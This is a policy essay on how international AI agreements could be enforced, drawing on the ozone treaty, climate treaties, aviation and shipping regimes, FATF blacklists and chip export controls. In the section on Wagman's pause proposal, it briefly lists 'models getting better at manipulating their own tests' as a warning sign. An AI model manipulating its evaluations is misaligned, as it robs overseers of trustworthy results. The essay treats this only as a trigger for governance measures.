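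Such a ban gives countries a stronger reason to join as membership grows. Suppose 20 identical countries each gain 1 from trade with each of the others, and the cuts required of members leave each with a net loss of 6. Without a trade ban, nobody joins. With a ban, members can trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If 13 others have joined, a country gets 7 by joining (13 from trade, less 6) and 6 by staying out, so it joins, and the next country has an even stronger reason to. But if only five have joined, a country gets −1 by joining and 14 by staying out. The treaty therefore needs some other way to reach the tipping point of 13 members.

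The economist Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, credits the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed compliance mechanisms. In his terms it is a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party finds worth joining and keeping without an outside enforcer. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves for one kind of prisoner's dilemma that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way. The limit varies with the problem, from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. Members of the Montreal Protocol can punish a cheat by refusing to trade with it, rather than by resuming the harmful activity themselves, as they would under pure reciprocity. They lose little business by doing so once most producers and customers are in the treaty.

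Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries faced trade restrictions if they stayed out and received money if they joined. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and both soon did. The fund has since approved about $4 billion in funding. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply.

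The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains that members report what they produce and that trade in the chemicals requires import and export licences. One country's records can therefore be used to check another's. Atmospheric measurements provide a further check. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although declared production was close to zero. Stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. AI has no comparable check, because a forbidden training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere that other countries could measure.

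Every country has now joined, and members have phased out nearly all of the original chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by about 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States alone. Members have rarely had to use the trade bans, so it is hard to say how much of this success the bans explain. The decisions of Taiwan and South Korea, both large exporters, suggest that the threat of trade bans mattered for at least some countries.

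### American leadership and substitutes for sale

The bans can't explain why the first members joined, since there were few other members to lose trade with. Joining was an easy decision for the United States. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits and cost it $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to the United States even if no other country had done so. The United States was therefore like the leader in the earlier example that would pay the whole bill itself.

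American industry also came to support international limits on CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, backed them in 1986. It expected new rules at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. It was also well placed to develop and sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which would have been almost impossible without the United States.

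A later amendment suggests how the regime works without American leadership. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that had replaced the older chemicals but strongly warm the climate. By the time the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, more than 130 other parties had joined, including China and India. In The Jordan Times, Barrett and his co-authors attribute its success to a trade measure that takes effect once enough countries take part. This is encouraging but not a clean test, because Congress had already passed a domestic law to reduce the same chemicals and American companies again had substitutes to sell, so other governments could reasonably expect the United States to join. The amendment also built on three decades of meetings, funding and trust, which supports Keohane's view that a regime is easier to maintain than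 to create.

Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. No company can sell a safe substitute that does everything the restricted model would do, and the country that would benefit most from protection would also lose the most business.

### Climate agreements without a penalty

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) observed at the time that the negotiators had put off the questions of how to enforce compliance and deter free riders. They also made those questions harder to answer later by counting only emissions within a country's borders, whereas the ozone treaty counts what a country consumes, including imports. According to Barrett's slides for FERDI, a French development foundation, counting emissions this way left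 Kyoto's obligations poorly suited to trade restrictions.

In 2001 the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), Canada and Japan feared that industry would move to countries without limits, and would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Participation held up, but the treaty required less. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 per cent above the 1990 level. The only penalty for missing a target was a stricter one in the next period, and Canada avoided it by withdrawing in 2011.

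Barrett concludes that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial action from them, all at the same time. Kyoto's record shows that compliance alone can be misleading. The countries that kept binding targets to the end of the first commitment period all met them, some by buying credits. But the targets were modest, and former communist countries had spare allowances because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about this kind of high compliance.

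Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance has no power to punish. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement imposed no penalty for leaving, and no other major emitter left. This is weak evidence of resilience, because members can set their targets as low as they like and so give up little by staying. Barrett tested the design in an experimental game, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports his conclusion that the design gives countries no assurance that others will do their part. The AI summit declarations have the same weakness to a greater degree, because they don't call for governments to set numerical targets at all.

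### A tariff on everyone outside

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked whether a trade penalty would have saved such an agreement. Countries in his club promise to keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum. They put the same percentage tariff on all goods from countries outside the club and none on one another's. He divided the world into 15 regions, each caring only about its own income, and looked for groups that no region would want to leave or join. He repeated this for every combination of four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent.

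In Nordhaus's model of climate agreements, no region joined without a tariff on non-members. When he started the model with Kyoto's original members and no penalty, the group dissolved in every run. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50 it took about 5 per cent, and at $100 a 10 per cent tariff did not persuade every region to join. More demanding commitments need larger penalties because countries will bear more to avoid them.

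His example for the United States shows where the incentive comes from. In it, other rich countries are already members and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | Result if the US joins | Result if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. A large buyer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Unlike most sanctions, such a tariff therefore gives the countries imposing it an incentive to punish outsiders.

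But the result depends on outsiders not retaliating. If retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion and changed nothing else, joining would still be better by $7.4 billion, though a wider trade war could eliminate that advantage too. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but governments may ignore such a ban. When the United States put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most countries' goods in 2025, despite its trade commitments, China retaliated within days.

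A tariff on all goods would spare customs officers from working out which ones involved a forbidden AI model, but the penalty would probably be too small. In Nordhaus's model, if every other region belonged to the club and the tariff were 2 per cent, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its economy in 2011, and much less than American investors now put into AI each year. A government that expected AI to decide its economic or military future would pay the tariff. The club could charge more, but Nordhaus thinks tariffs begin to seriously burden the trading system at 10 per cent.

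### Aircraft and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that national regulators enforce ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' oversight meets them. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and the FAA can stop them from flying there at all.

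Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. India recovered in 15 months. Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025, probably in part because its national airline had just stopped flying to the United States and had little to lose. ICAO had also raised a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and Japan, South Korea and China had limited new flights by Thai airlines. Those markets mattered greatly to Thailand, which resolved ICAO's concern by October 2017. A rating thus has most effect on countries that want access to the market that depends on it, which need not be the American one. The European Union also keeps a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace.

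Enforcement at sea relies much less on one country. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets rules on safety and pollution, and the country whose flag a ship flies is supposed to make sure it follows them. Many owners choose the flags of countries that supervise them lightly, so port states also inspect foreign ships and can detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. Most of Europe's coastal states and Canada share this work under a 1982 agreement known as the Paris memorandum. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 per cent end in detention. They record the results in a common database, so a ship that fails an inspection in Rotterdam is likely to get closer attention in Barcelona.

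There are nine such regional groups. The United States belongs to none of them, and its Coast Guard inspects ships separately. A port that inspects strictly might lose business to a laxer neighbour, so the Paris group assigns each member a share of the inspections. Ships from countries outside a pollution treaty get no better treatment than members' ships, which removes much of the advantage of staying out. Barrett and his co-authors say that more than 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that meet the specifications of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. American pressure helped establish the equipment standards in the 1970s, but other countries' ports now do most of the checking.

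Exclusion works badly against operators who have enough customers elsewhere. Several hundred old tankers, for example, carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil under doubtful or false flags and mostly avoid ports that would detain them.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues want to govern civilian AI in much the same way. They would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, rather than companies or models. A country would have to license the development of any model above a compute threshold (they suggest 10^24 FLOP), the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The IAIO would check whether the country had adequate laws and could enforce them. It could also monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff to do so.

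Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to it. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each government chooses whether to adopt the restrictions, from a strong one, in which a country must adopt them to be certified.

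The strong version is meant to reverse the usual free-rider problem, so that governments need collective action to stop enforcement rather than to start it. Suppose there are ten certified countries, each gaining 1 a year from AI trade with each of the others, and that trade with one uncertified country would be worth 3 a year to each. Under ordinary sanctions, a government that kept trading with the outsider would gain 3 and lose almost nothing. Under the strong version, it would also lose its certificate and the 9 it gains from trade with the other certified countries. A government that wanted to spare the outsider would therefore have to persuade the others to change the rules.

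This is an improvement, but someone still has to make the political decision to declare that a country has failed, or that a member has stopped enforcing the bans. An important country will lobby against such a finding. The free-rider problem partly moves to the IAIO's board, whose members may each prefer not to offend a powerful state. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the countries most advanced in AI, which would encourage those countries to join but also help them protect themselves.

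| Regime | Who detects a breach | Who punishes | What punishing costs | If the United States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Members, through reports and licences, and scientists who sample the air | All members, by refusing trade | Little, because outsiders have few suppliers or customers left | The fund would lose about a fifth of its income, and scientists some of their data |
| Aviation | ICAO auditors and foreign regulators | Countries the airlines want to fly to | Fewer flights for their own travellers | Bans in Europe and Asia would remain |
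| Shipping | Port inspectors | Each port state | Mainly inspectors' time | Little would change outside American ports |
| Certified AI (proposed) | National regulators, audited by the IAIO | All certified countries | Loss of the outsider's AI products and customers | Other members might leave too |

In countries with frontier companies, national regulators would detect nearly all violations. Trager and colleagues prefer this because international inspectors might carry trade secrets from one country to another. But other countries would then depend on a regulator whose own government would suffer if the regulator reported a failure. The definition of civilian AI also excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could move its most dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

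### What customs officers can't see

The ozone treaty's members faced an early version of the tracing problem. The treaty called for them to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A car designed using an uncertified model would be just as hard to recognise, and far more products may soon involve AI than ever involved CFCs. Certified governments could still require companies to declare which models they use and fine them for lying. This would probably work for large firms and for AI sold as a product, but much less well for AI used within a supply chain.

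Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained file for anyone to download, are even harder to control through trade restrictions. A company in a certified country could run such a model on its own computers without importing anything or paying a foreign supplier. A certified government could forbid businesses to use it, but criminals, the users other countries have most reason to fear, would ignore the rule. The developer may also earn little from foreign sales, so losing them would not deter it much. Certification would still put pressure on the developer's government, because other exporters in the same country would lose business over the release and would want regulation. American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason.

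Remote access could weaken the trade restrictions in two ways. First, a developer in an uncertified country could train its model in a certified country's data centre. The licences are meant to prevent this by barring data centre operators from selling computing to unlicensed firms and requiring them to report frontier training. Second, outsiders could sell AI services over the internet to users in certified countries. Governments can block payments and stop cloud companies from hosting the service, which would keep it out of most businesses, though a determined individual could still reach it.

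Trade law may be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Trager and colleagues point out that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions to protect life, health and security, and that bans based on an international standard are easier to defend. Certifying countries also has a precedent in the United States' ban on shrimp from countries it has not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. WTO judges at first found that the United States was applying the ban unfairly, but accepted it in 2001 after the United States made it more flexible.

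An import ban on AI would also have to pass a test of necessity, in which judges would ask how much it contributed to safety and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A ban on a dangerous model might well pass, but a ban on toys designed with an ordinary model probably would not, so the widest version of the import rule is the weakest in law as well as in practice. In any case, the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU, China, Japan and others have set up a substitute for disputes among themselves, but it doesn't bind the United States.

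### If the United States or China has no certificate

In the earlier example, a certified country would not give up nine partners for an outsider worth 3. But suppose several members have already left and now trade freely with the outsider and with one another. Each departure makes staying less attractive and leaving more attractive. The table shows how many members must leave before the rest would do better to follow.

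| Value of trade with the outsider | Departures that make the rest want to follow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 10 | None: each would leave at once |

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade that reduced the strong version to the basic one, if the arrangement survived at all. Many countries depend so heavily on American models and cloud services that the United States may be close to the last row of the table for them. China is probably further up the table for most rich countries and further down for some of its neighbours and trading partners. A scheme that included the United States might therefore survive without China, although China has a large home market and could give its models away. A scheme that included China but not the United States would be much harder to hold together. Its members might control some inputs that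 American companies need, such as chip-making equipment, but withholding them would invite retaliation.

Trade threats have changed US policy before. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO found them unlawful. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, and Barrett notes that President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. But steel was worth much less to the United States than AI is now, and the EU was defending its own exports, so it had no free-rider problem to overcome.

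Other countries have also overruled an American safety regulator. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it a day later. China and the EU excluded one product after a visible disaster, but did not declare American oversight as a whole inadequate, which would have affected every American airline. Governments would probably find it easier to exclude one American AI model than to withdraw a certificate from the United States, so a certification scheme should allow both.

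The United States can also punish countries that enforce a rule. In October 2025 the IMO's members met to adopt a charge on greenhouse-gas emissions from ships, which they had provisionally approved that April. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with visa restrictions and port fees, among other penalties. The members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Their ports could have collected the charge without American help, but too few governments were willing to defy the United States by adopting it.

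## Blacklists and punishment by private markets

The United States could easily have identified and punished any government that adopted the shipping charge. A blacklist exposes governments less, because they only publish the names of countries that fall short of a standard. Private firms that want to avoid risky customers then do most of the punishing. Governments have used this method for decades against money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income.

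The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the standards and runs the lists. According to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a briefing from a Geneva research centre, the G7 group of rich democracies founded it, and its 16 original members included most major financial centres. CNAS (2022) describes it as a 65-person body. It has about 40 members and no treaty. Its recommendations have no legal force, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through nine regional bodies.

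### From a bad report to a new law

About once every ten years, outside experts review each country's laws and visit to see how well they work. A country with too many failing grades gets a year to fix the problems. If it hasn't done enough by then, the FATF's members can put it on the grey list, which they revise three times a year. The country's government commits to an action plan, and the FATF removes the country after a visit confirms that it has carried out nearly all of the plan. The FATF also keeps a blacklist of countries against which it wants others to take special measures. For years the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, but the FATF added Myanmar in 2022 on milder terms.

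Banks respond to a grey listing even though it doesn't oblige them to drop any customer. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained why. National laws require banks to know who their customers are and to look harder at the risky ones, and in 2021 regulators fined banks nearly $2 billion for failures of this kind. Banks have to work out for themselves which customers are risky, so a published list of countries is useful to them. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some banks stop serving it altogether.

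Local banks need foreign partners to move money abroad, so they press their own government to pass the missing laws. In the Philippines, remittance companies also lobbied for them. Morse calls this process *unofficial market enforcement*.

She first tested the idea in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), using quarterly data on international bank lending from 2010 to 2015. After controlling for growth, inflation, debt and similar factors, she found that lending to a country was about 15 per cent lower while that country was on the list.

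In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Morse also looked at whether governments had passed strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that the FATF never listed had such a law, and none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all the listed countries had one, whereas an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of passing one in the same time. Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to act, which fits the five-year figures if she means the chance in any given month. An unlisted country has a 0.75 chance of still lacking the law after five years. For a listed country that chance would be 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 0.1, so about 90 per cent of listed countries would have a law.

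This is a large effect by the standards of international agreements, but its size doesn't show that banks caused it, because a listing also brings embarrassment and an action plan that may require the same law. Morse's best evidence for the banks' role is that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest.

### Whether banks really punish listed countries

In 2024 two other political scientists re-ran Morse's test of bank lending and found no clear evidence that banks punished listed countries. Gaps in the data on control variables such as growth and debt had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. Leaving those controls out barely changed the result within the smaller sample, and it allowed the two researchers to include all 47. The estimated fall in lending then shrank to between 2 and 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. They also extended the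 period to 2020, used a newer method designed for countries that join a list at different times, and found no clear effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

The newer method can't rule out Morse's 15 per cent, because its margin of error for lending runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent. The simpler calculation with all 47 countries counts against an average effect that large, though a few countries could still have suffered badly.

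The two researchers also interviewed people who help banks screen their customers. Banks consult dozens of lists, which often disagree, and buy detailed records on individual clients. A group of leading global banks has a standard questionnaire of 107 questions for assessing clients, none about the FATF's lists. The researchers conclude that governments pass laws because nearly everyone believes a listing does serious financial damage, whether or not it does. They add that much of the compliance is for show.

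Another team followed 177 countries from 2000 to 2020 and did find links between listings and many financial measures. Development aid fell while countries were on the list and stayed lower afterwards. Between 2010 and 2015, stock-market values fell too, although some measures of local banks' health improved. The team cautions that the listings may not have caused these changes, because listings and financial trouble may share a cause. A government that supervises its banks badly, for example, might both scare off investors and fail its FATF review.

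*Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cause because it uses the exact timing of the FATF's announcements. It finds that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after a grey listing. An earlier study, summarised in White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, put the fall in capital inflows at 7.6 per cent of GDP. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) studied the effect of the FATF's reviews rather than its listings. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4 per cent on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent, so some investors seem to like the stricter rules.

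Being blacklisted probably costs most countries some money, but estimates vary too widely to say how much. The effect on their laws is much clearer. If countries change their laws mainly because they fear the financial cost, the threat takes little effort to make, but it may fail against a government that can calculate the real cost for itself, as the United States and China certainly could.

### Where the banks' motive comes from

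The United States built much of this system. It made money laundering a crime in the 1980s, and its officials soon saw that American banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries didn't do the same. They took the problem to the G7, which created the FATF. This is close to what Kindleberger expected of a leader, except that the United States then got other governments, and eventually private banks, to share the work.

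American power also helps to explain why banks are so careful. A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account with a bank in the United States, and the US Treasury can forbid American banks to provide one. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed such a ban against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing. BNP Paribas, a much larger French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions.

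There is good evidence that banks also act without instructions. Morse describes banks in emerging economies that adopted the FATF's standards before their own governments did, because they feared losing their foreign partners. So many international banks have left poor countries that the FATF now tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. For a time, hardly any foreign banks would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse also points to the roughly 1,000 companies that went beyond what sanctions required by leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

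But a bank can act without instructions and still be responding to the threat of a government fine. Suppose it earns $1 million a year in a small country, and a listing adds 0.3 per cent to its yearly risk of a $500 million fine. The expected cost is $1.5 million, so the bank leaves. If American regulators lost interest and the largest likely fine fell to $50 million, the expected cost would be $150,000 and the bank would stay.

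Other governments could keep part of this private enforcement going without the United States. The EU has its own list of high-risk countries and requires European banks to check business with them more closely. Washington also does not control the FATF's decisions. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) notes that the FATF has grey-listed at least 18 American allies. It also argues that the FATF spares the United States the burden of publishing more lists of its own, which gives Washington a reason to stay in it. Still, the dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten foreign-exchange trades, and no other currency gives a regulator the same reach. Private enforcement therefore seems able to run without daily direction from a dominant state, but nobody has yet built it without such a state.

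This enforcement costs governments little, which helps with the free-rider problem, but banks and their customers pay for it. Morse cites estimates that compliance costs American and Canadian financial institutions alone $31 billion to $32 billion. The people who lose access to banking are often poor and live in countries where banks already earned little.

The FATF is also lenient toward powerful countries when it compiles its lists. Afronomicslaw (2024) counts Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy and points out that the FATF has never listed any of them. The United States has never been on the grey list either, although in 2016 the FATF's assessors gave it their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

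### Wagman's two proposals

Shlomit Wagman once chaired the FATF's risk group and led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Governments would begin with broad norms on widely recognized risks, then turn them into criteria based on results rather than technical procedures. Panels of public and private experts would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that sustaining the pressure would take a broader coalition such as the G20.

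She is right about the private companies, but judging results may be harder than she suggests, since the FATF itself is still debating how to measure them. The Washington Examiner's *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog’s blind spot* (2024) complains that Turkey left the grey list in June 2024 by satisfying the technical rules, despite concerns that its government supported Hamas. The writer is a critic of the Turkish government, but the same risk exists elsewhere, since an AI developer could publish an excellent safety policy and ignore it.

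Wagman's second proposal, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), is for rivals that don't trust each other to agree in advance on warning signs and on which development work would slow or stop when one appeared. The signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. The pause would come before a model reached the dangerous capability. She accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, and aims only to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

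This is more practical than a permanent speed limit, because each side can keep working until a sign appears. Both governments have some reason to agree on the signs early, while neither can be sure whose companies will trigger the pause. But a government that expects its companies to stay ahead will expect them to trigger it, so it may hold out for signs that come late or are easy to dispute.

Most of the signs are also visible only from inside a company. Computing power is the main exception, but a jump in it is hard to define. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so ordinary growth is about fourfold each year.

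As a rough rule, a penalty deters a violation only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If a state would gain 10 by ignoring a pause and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 20. If the chance of detection is only one in five, the penalty has to exceed 50. If customers and insurers could together impose a loss of 5, that might be enough to make a company hand over a late safety report, but governments would have to impose most of the penalty for breaking a pause.

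### What an AI blacklist would need

| Requirement | Money laundering | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable standard | 40 recommendations and a handbook of nearly 200 pages for assessors | Companies' own thresholds |
| Assessors with access | Outside experts who visit each country | Access that companies grant voluntarily |
| Someone to publish the list | The FATF | Nobody |
| Private firms with a reason to act | Banks that fear fines | Insurers, lenders, cloud companies and customers with weaker or conflicting reasons |

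The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. A blacklist could start with simpler criteria, such as whether a developer reports serious incidents and lets outsiders test its models before release. This would resemble the FATF's early emphasis on whether a country had the right laws, and no one would have to settle how dangerous a model is.

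Access for outside reviewers is further off. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside frontier companies. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would choose them, and doubts that an industry-run body should judge the industry's risks. The FATF's reviewers come from outside the government under review, and a government that refused them could expect to be listed. According to a report described in the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a similar arrangement earlier in 2026, when they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. Competitors would have the skill to find problems but also a motive to exaggerate them. Morse has since co-authored *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which addresses the same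 problem.

The banks' motive is the hardest part to copy. Insurers might enforce a blacklist, because they pay when something goes wrong and could charge a listed developer more or refuse to cover it. But they have little experience of AI losses on which to base a price, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A rich developer can also operate without insurance unless the law requires liability cover, as it does for the owners of oil tankers and nuclear plants. Even then, premiums wouldn't reflect the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for them.

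Lenders care about being repaid. They might avoid a developer that a regulator could shut down, but once they have financed a data centre, a pause in training threatens their money too. Cloud companies earn money from training runs, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in the developers that rent their computers. They may well report stolen accounts or obvious crimes, but they have little reason to turn away a major customer because its name is on a list. (Governments can order them to refuse, which is a matter for the next section.)

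Large customers are more promising. Banks, hospitals and government departments already ask their software suppliers for security audits, and they could also ask whether a developer is on a safety blacklist at almost no extra cost. But a company may lose far more by dropping the best AI supplier than a bank loses by leaving a small country. If a hospital group gains $20 million a year from using the best model instead of the second best, it will switch only if staying with a blacklisted developer has an expected cost above $20 million. At present no regulator fines customers for buying from developers with poor safety practices, so the expected cost is mostly embarrassment and the chance of a faulty product.

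A blacklist is also slow. The FATF first used one 11 years after its foundation, introduced the present system ten years after that, and typically keeps a country on the list for three or four years. That pace is little help to a state that has only a couple of months to respond to a rival's cheating. Governments also cannot easily end the punishment. Morse warns that firms which have left a country may not return when officials want them to, and Lagarda and Verastegui Lira find that inflows regain only 40 to 70 per cent of what they lost after a country is delisted. If a developer expected customers to stay away even after it fixed its problems, it would have less reason to fix them.

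The method would probably work best on smaller targets, such as a new developer that needs foreign customers or a middle-sized country that wants foreign companies to build data centres there. It would put much less pressure on the countries most important to frontier AI. The Korea Times reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU about 5 per cent. The FATF's lists have mostly affected countries that depend on foreign banks, and neither the United States nor China depends on foreign computing in that way.

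If the United States refused to take part, other governments could still publish a blacklist, and some private firms abroad might act on it. Insurance is the most interesting case because the two largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers, are in Germany and Switzerland. But a blacklisted American developer would probably keep its American lenders and data centres. It would lose mainly foreign customers, whose governments would first have to give them a reason to leave.

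## Control of chips and cloud computing

A blacklisted developer can keep training models as long as it has the computing power. Very few companies can make the chips this requires, so whoever controls those companies can stop a project by withholding chips, regardless of what the developer's customers and lenders think. A stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers is called a *chokepoint*. The United States has used the chokepoints in AI chips against China since 2022, though its aim was to stay ahead of China rather than to enforce a safety commitment.

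### Who makes an AI chip

| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments with control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with design software from Synopsys and Cadence | United States |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
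| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Data centres | Mostly large American cloud companies | The owner's government and the host country's |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through hardware, describes how few companies the supply chain for advanced chips depends on. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only three firms make that memory.

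Each stage of chip production depends on the others, so several countries can block it and none can do it alone. Nvidia has no factory that could make its chips, and ASML's machines contain light sources from San Diego and mirrors from Germany. Data centres are easier to build, and more than one country can have control over them. The operator of a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips has to follow Malaysian law and, because of the chips, American law too.

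### The foreign direct product rule

Export controls normally cover goods leaving the country that imposes them. The American *foreign direct product rule* also covers goods made abroad if American technology or software was used directly to make them, or if they came from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of American technology.

TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, needs an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei designs in China, because TSMC's factories use Californian equipment. This rule applies even if no American company is a party to the sale and the chips never enter the United States. When the United States applied it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Washington could have fined TSMC or cut it off from tools, spare parts and software that it could not replace.

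The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, extended the rule to advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2024 it added eight categories covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology, and extended the controls to more goods made outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had already restricted such sales under their own laws, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. A government can therefore keep some independence from the rule by enforcing similar controls itself.

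The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in principle agree on their own to withhold new lithography machines, processors and memory from any buyer, including American companies, whose government did not accept inspections of large training runs. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so the legal tools exist, although it made that decision under American pressure.

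The four countries would suffer greatly if they used this veto against the United States. North American customers provide roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, all four countries depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington could withhold parts and software that their factories need. The four could much more easily maintain controls on other countries if the United States lost interest. They would still have to replace American intelligence on who was buying the chips, and they would lose sales that American competitors might pick up.

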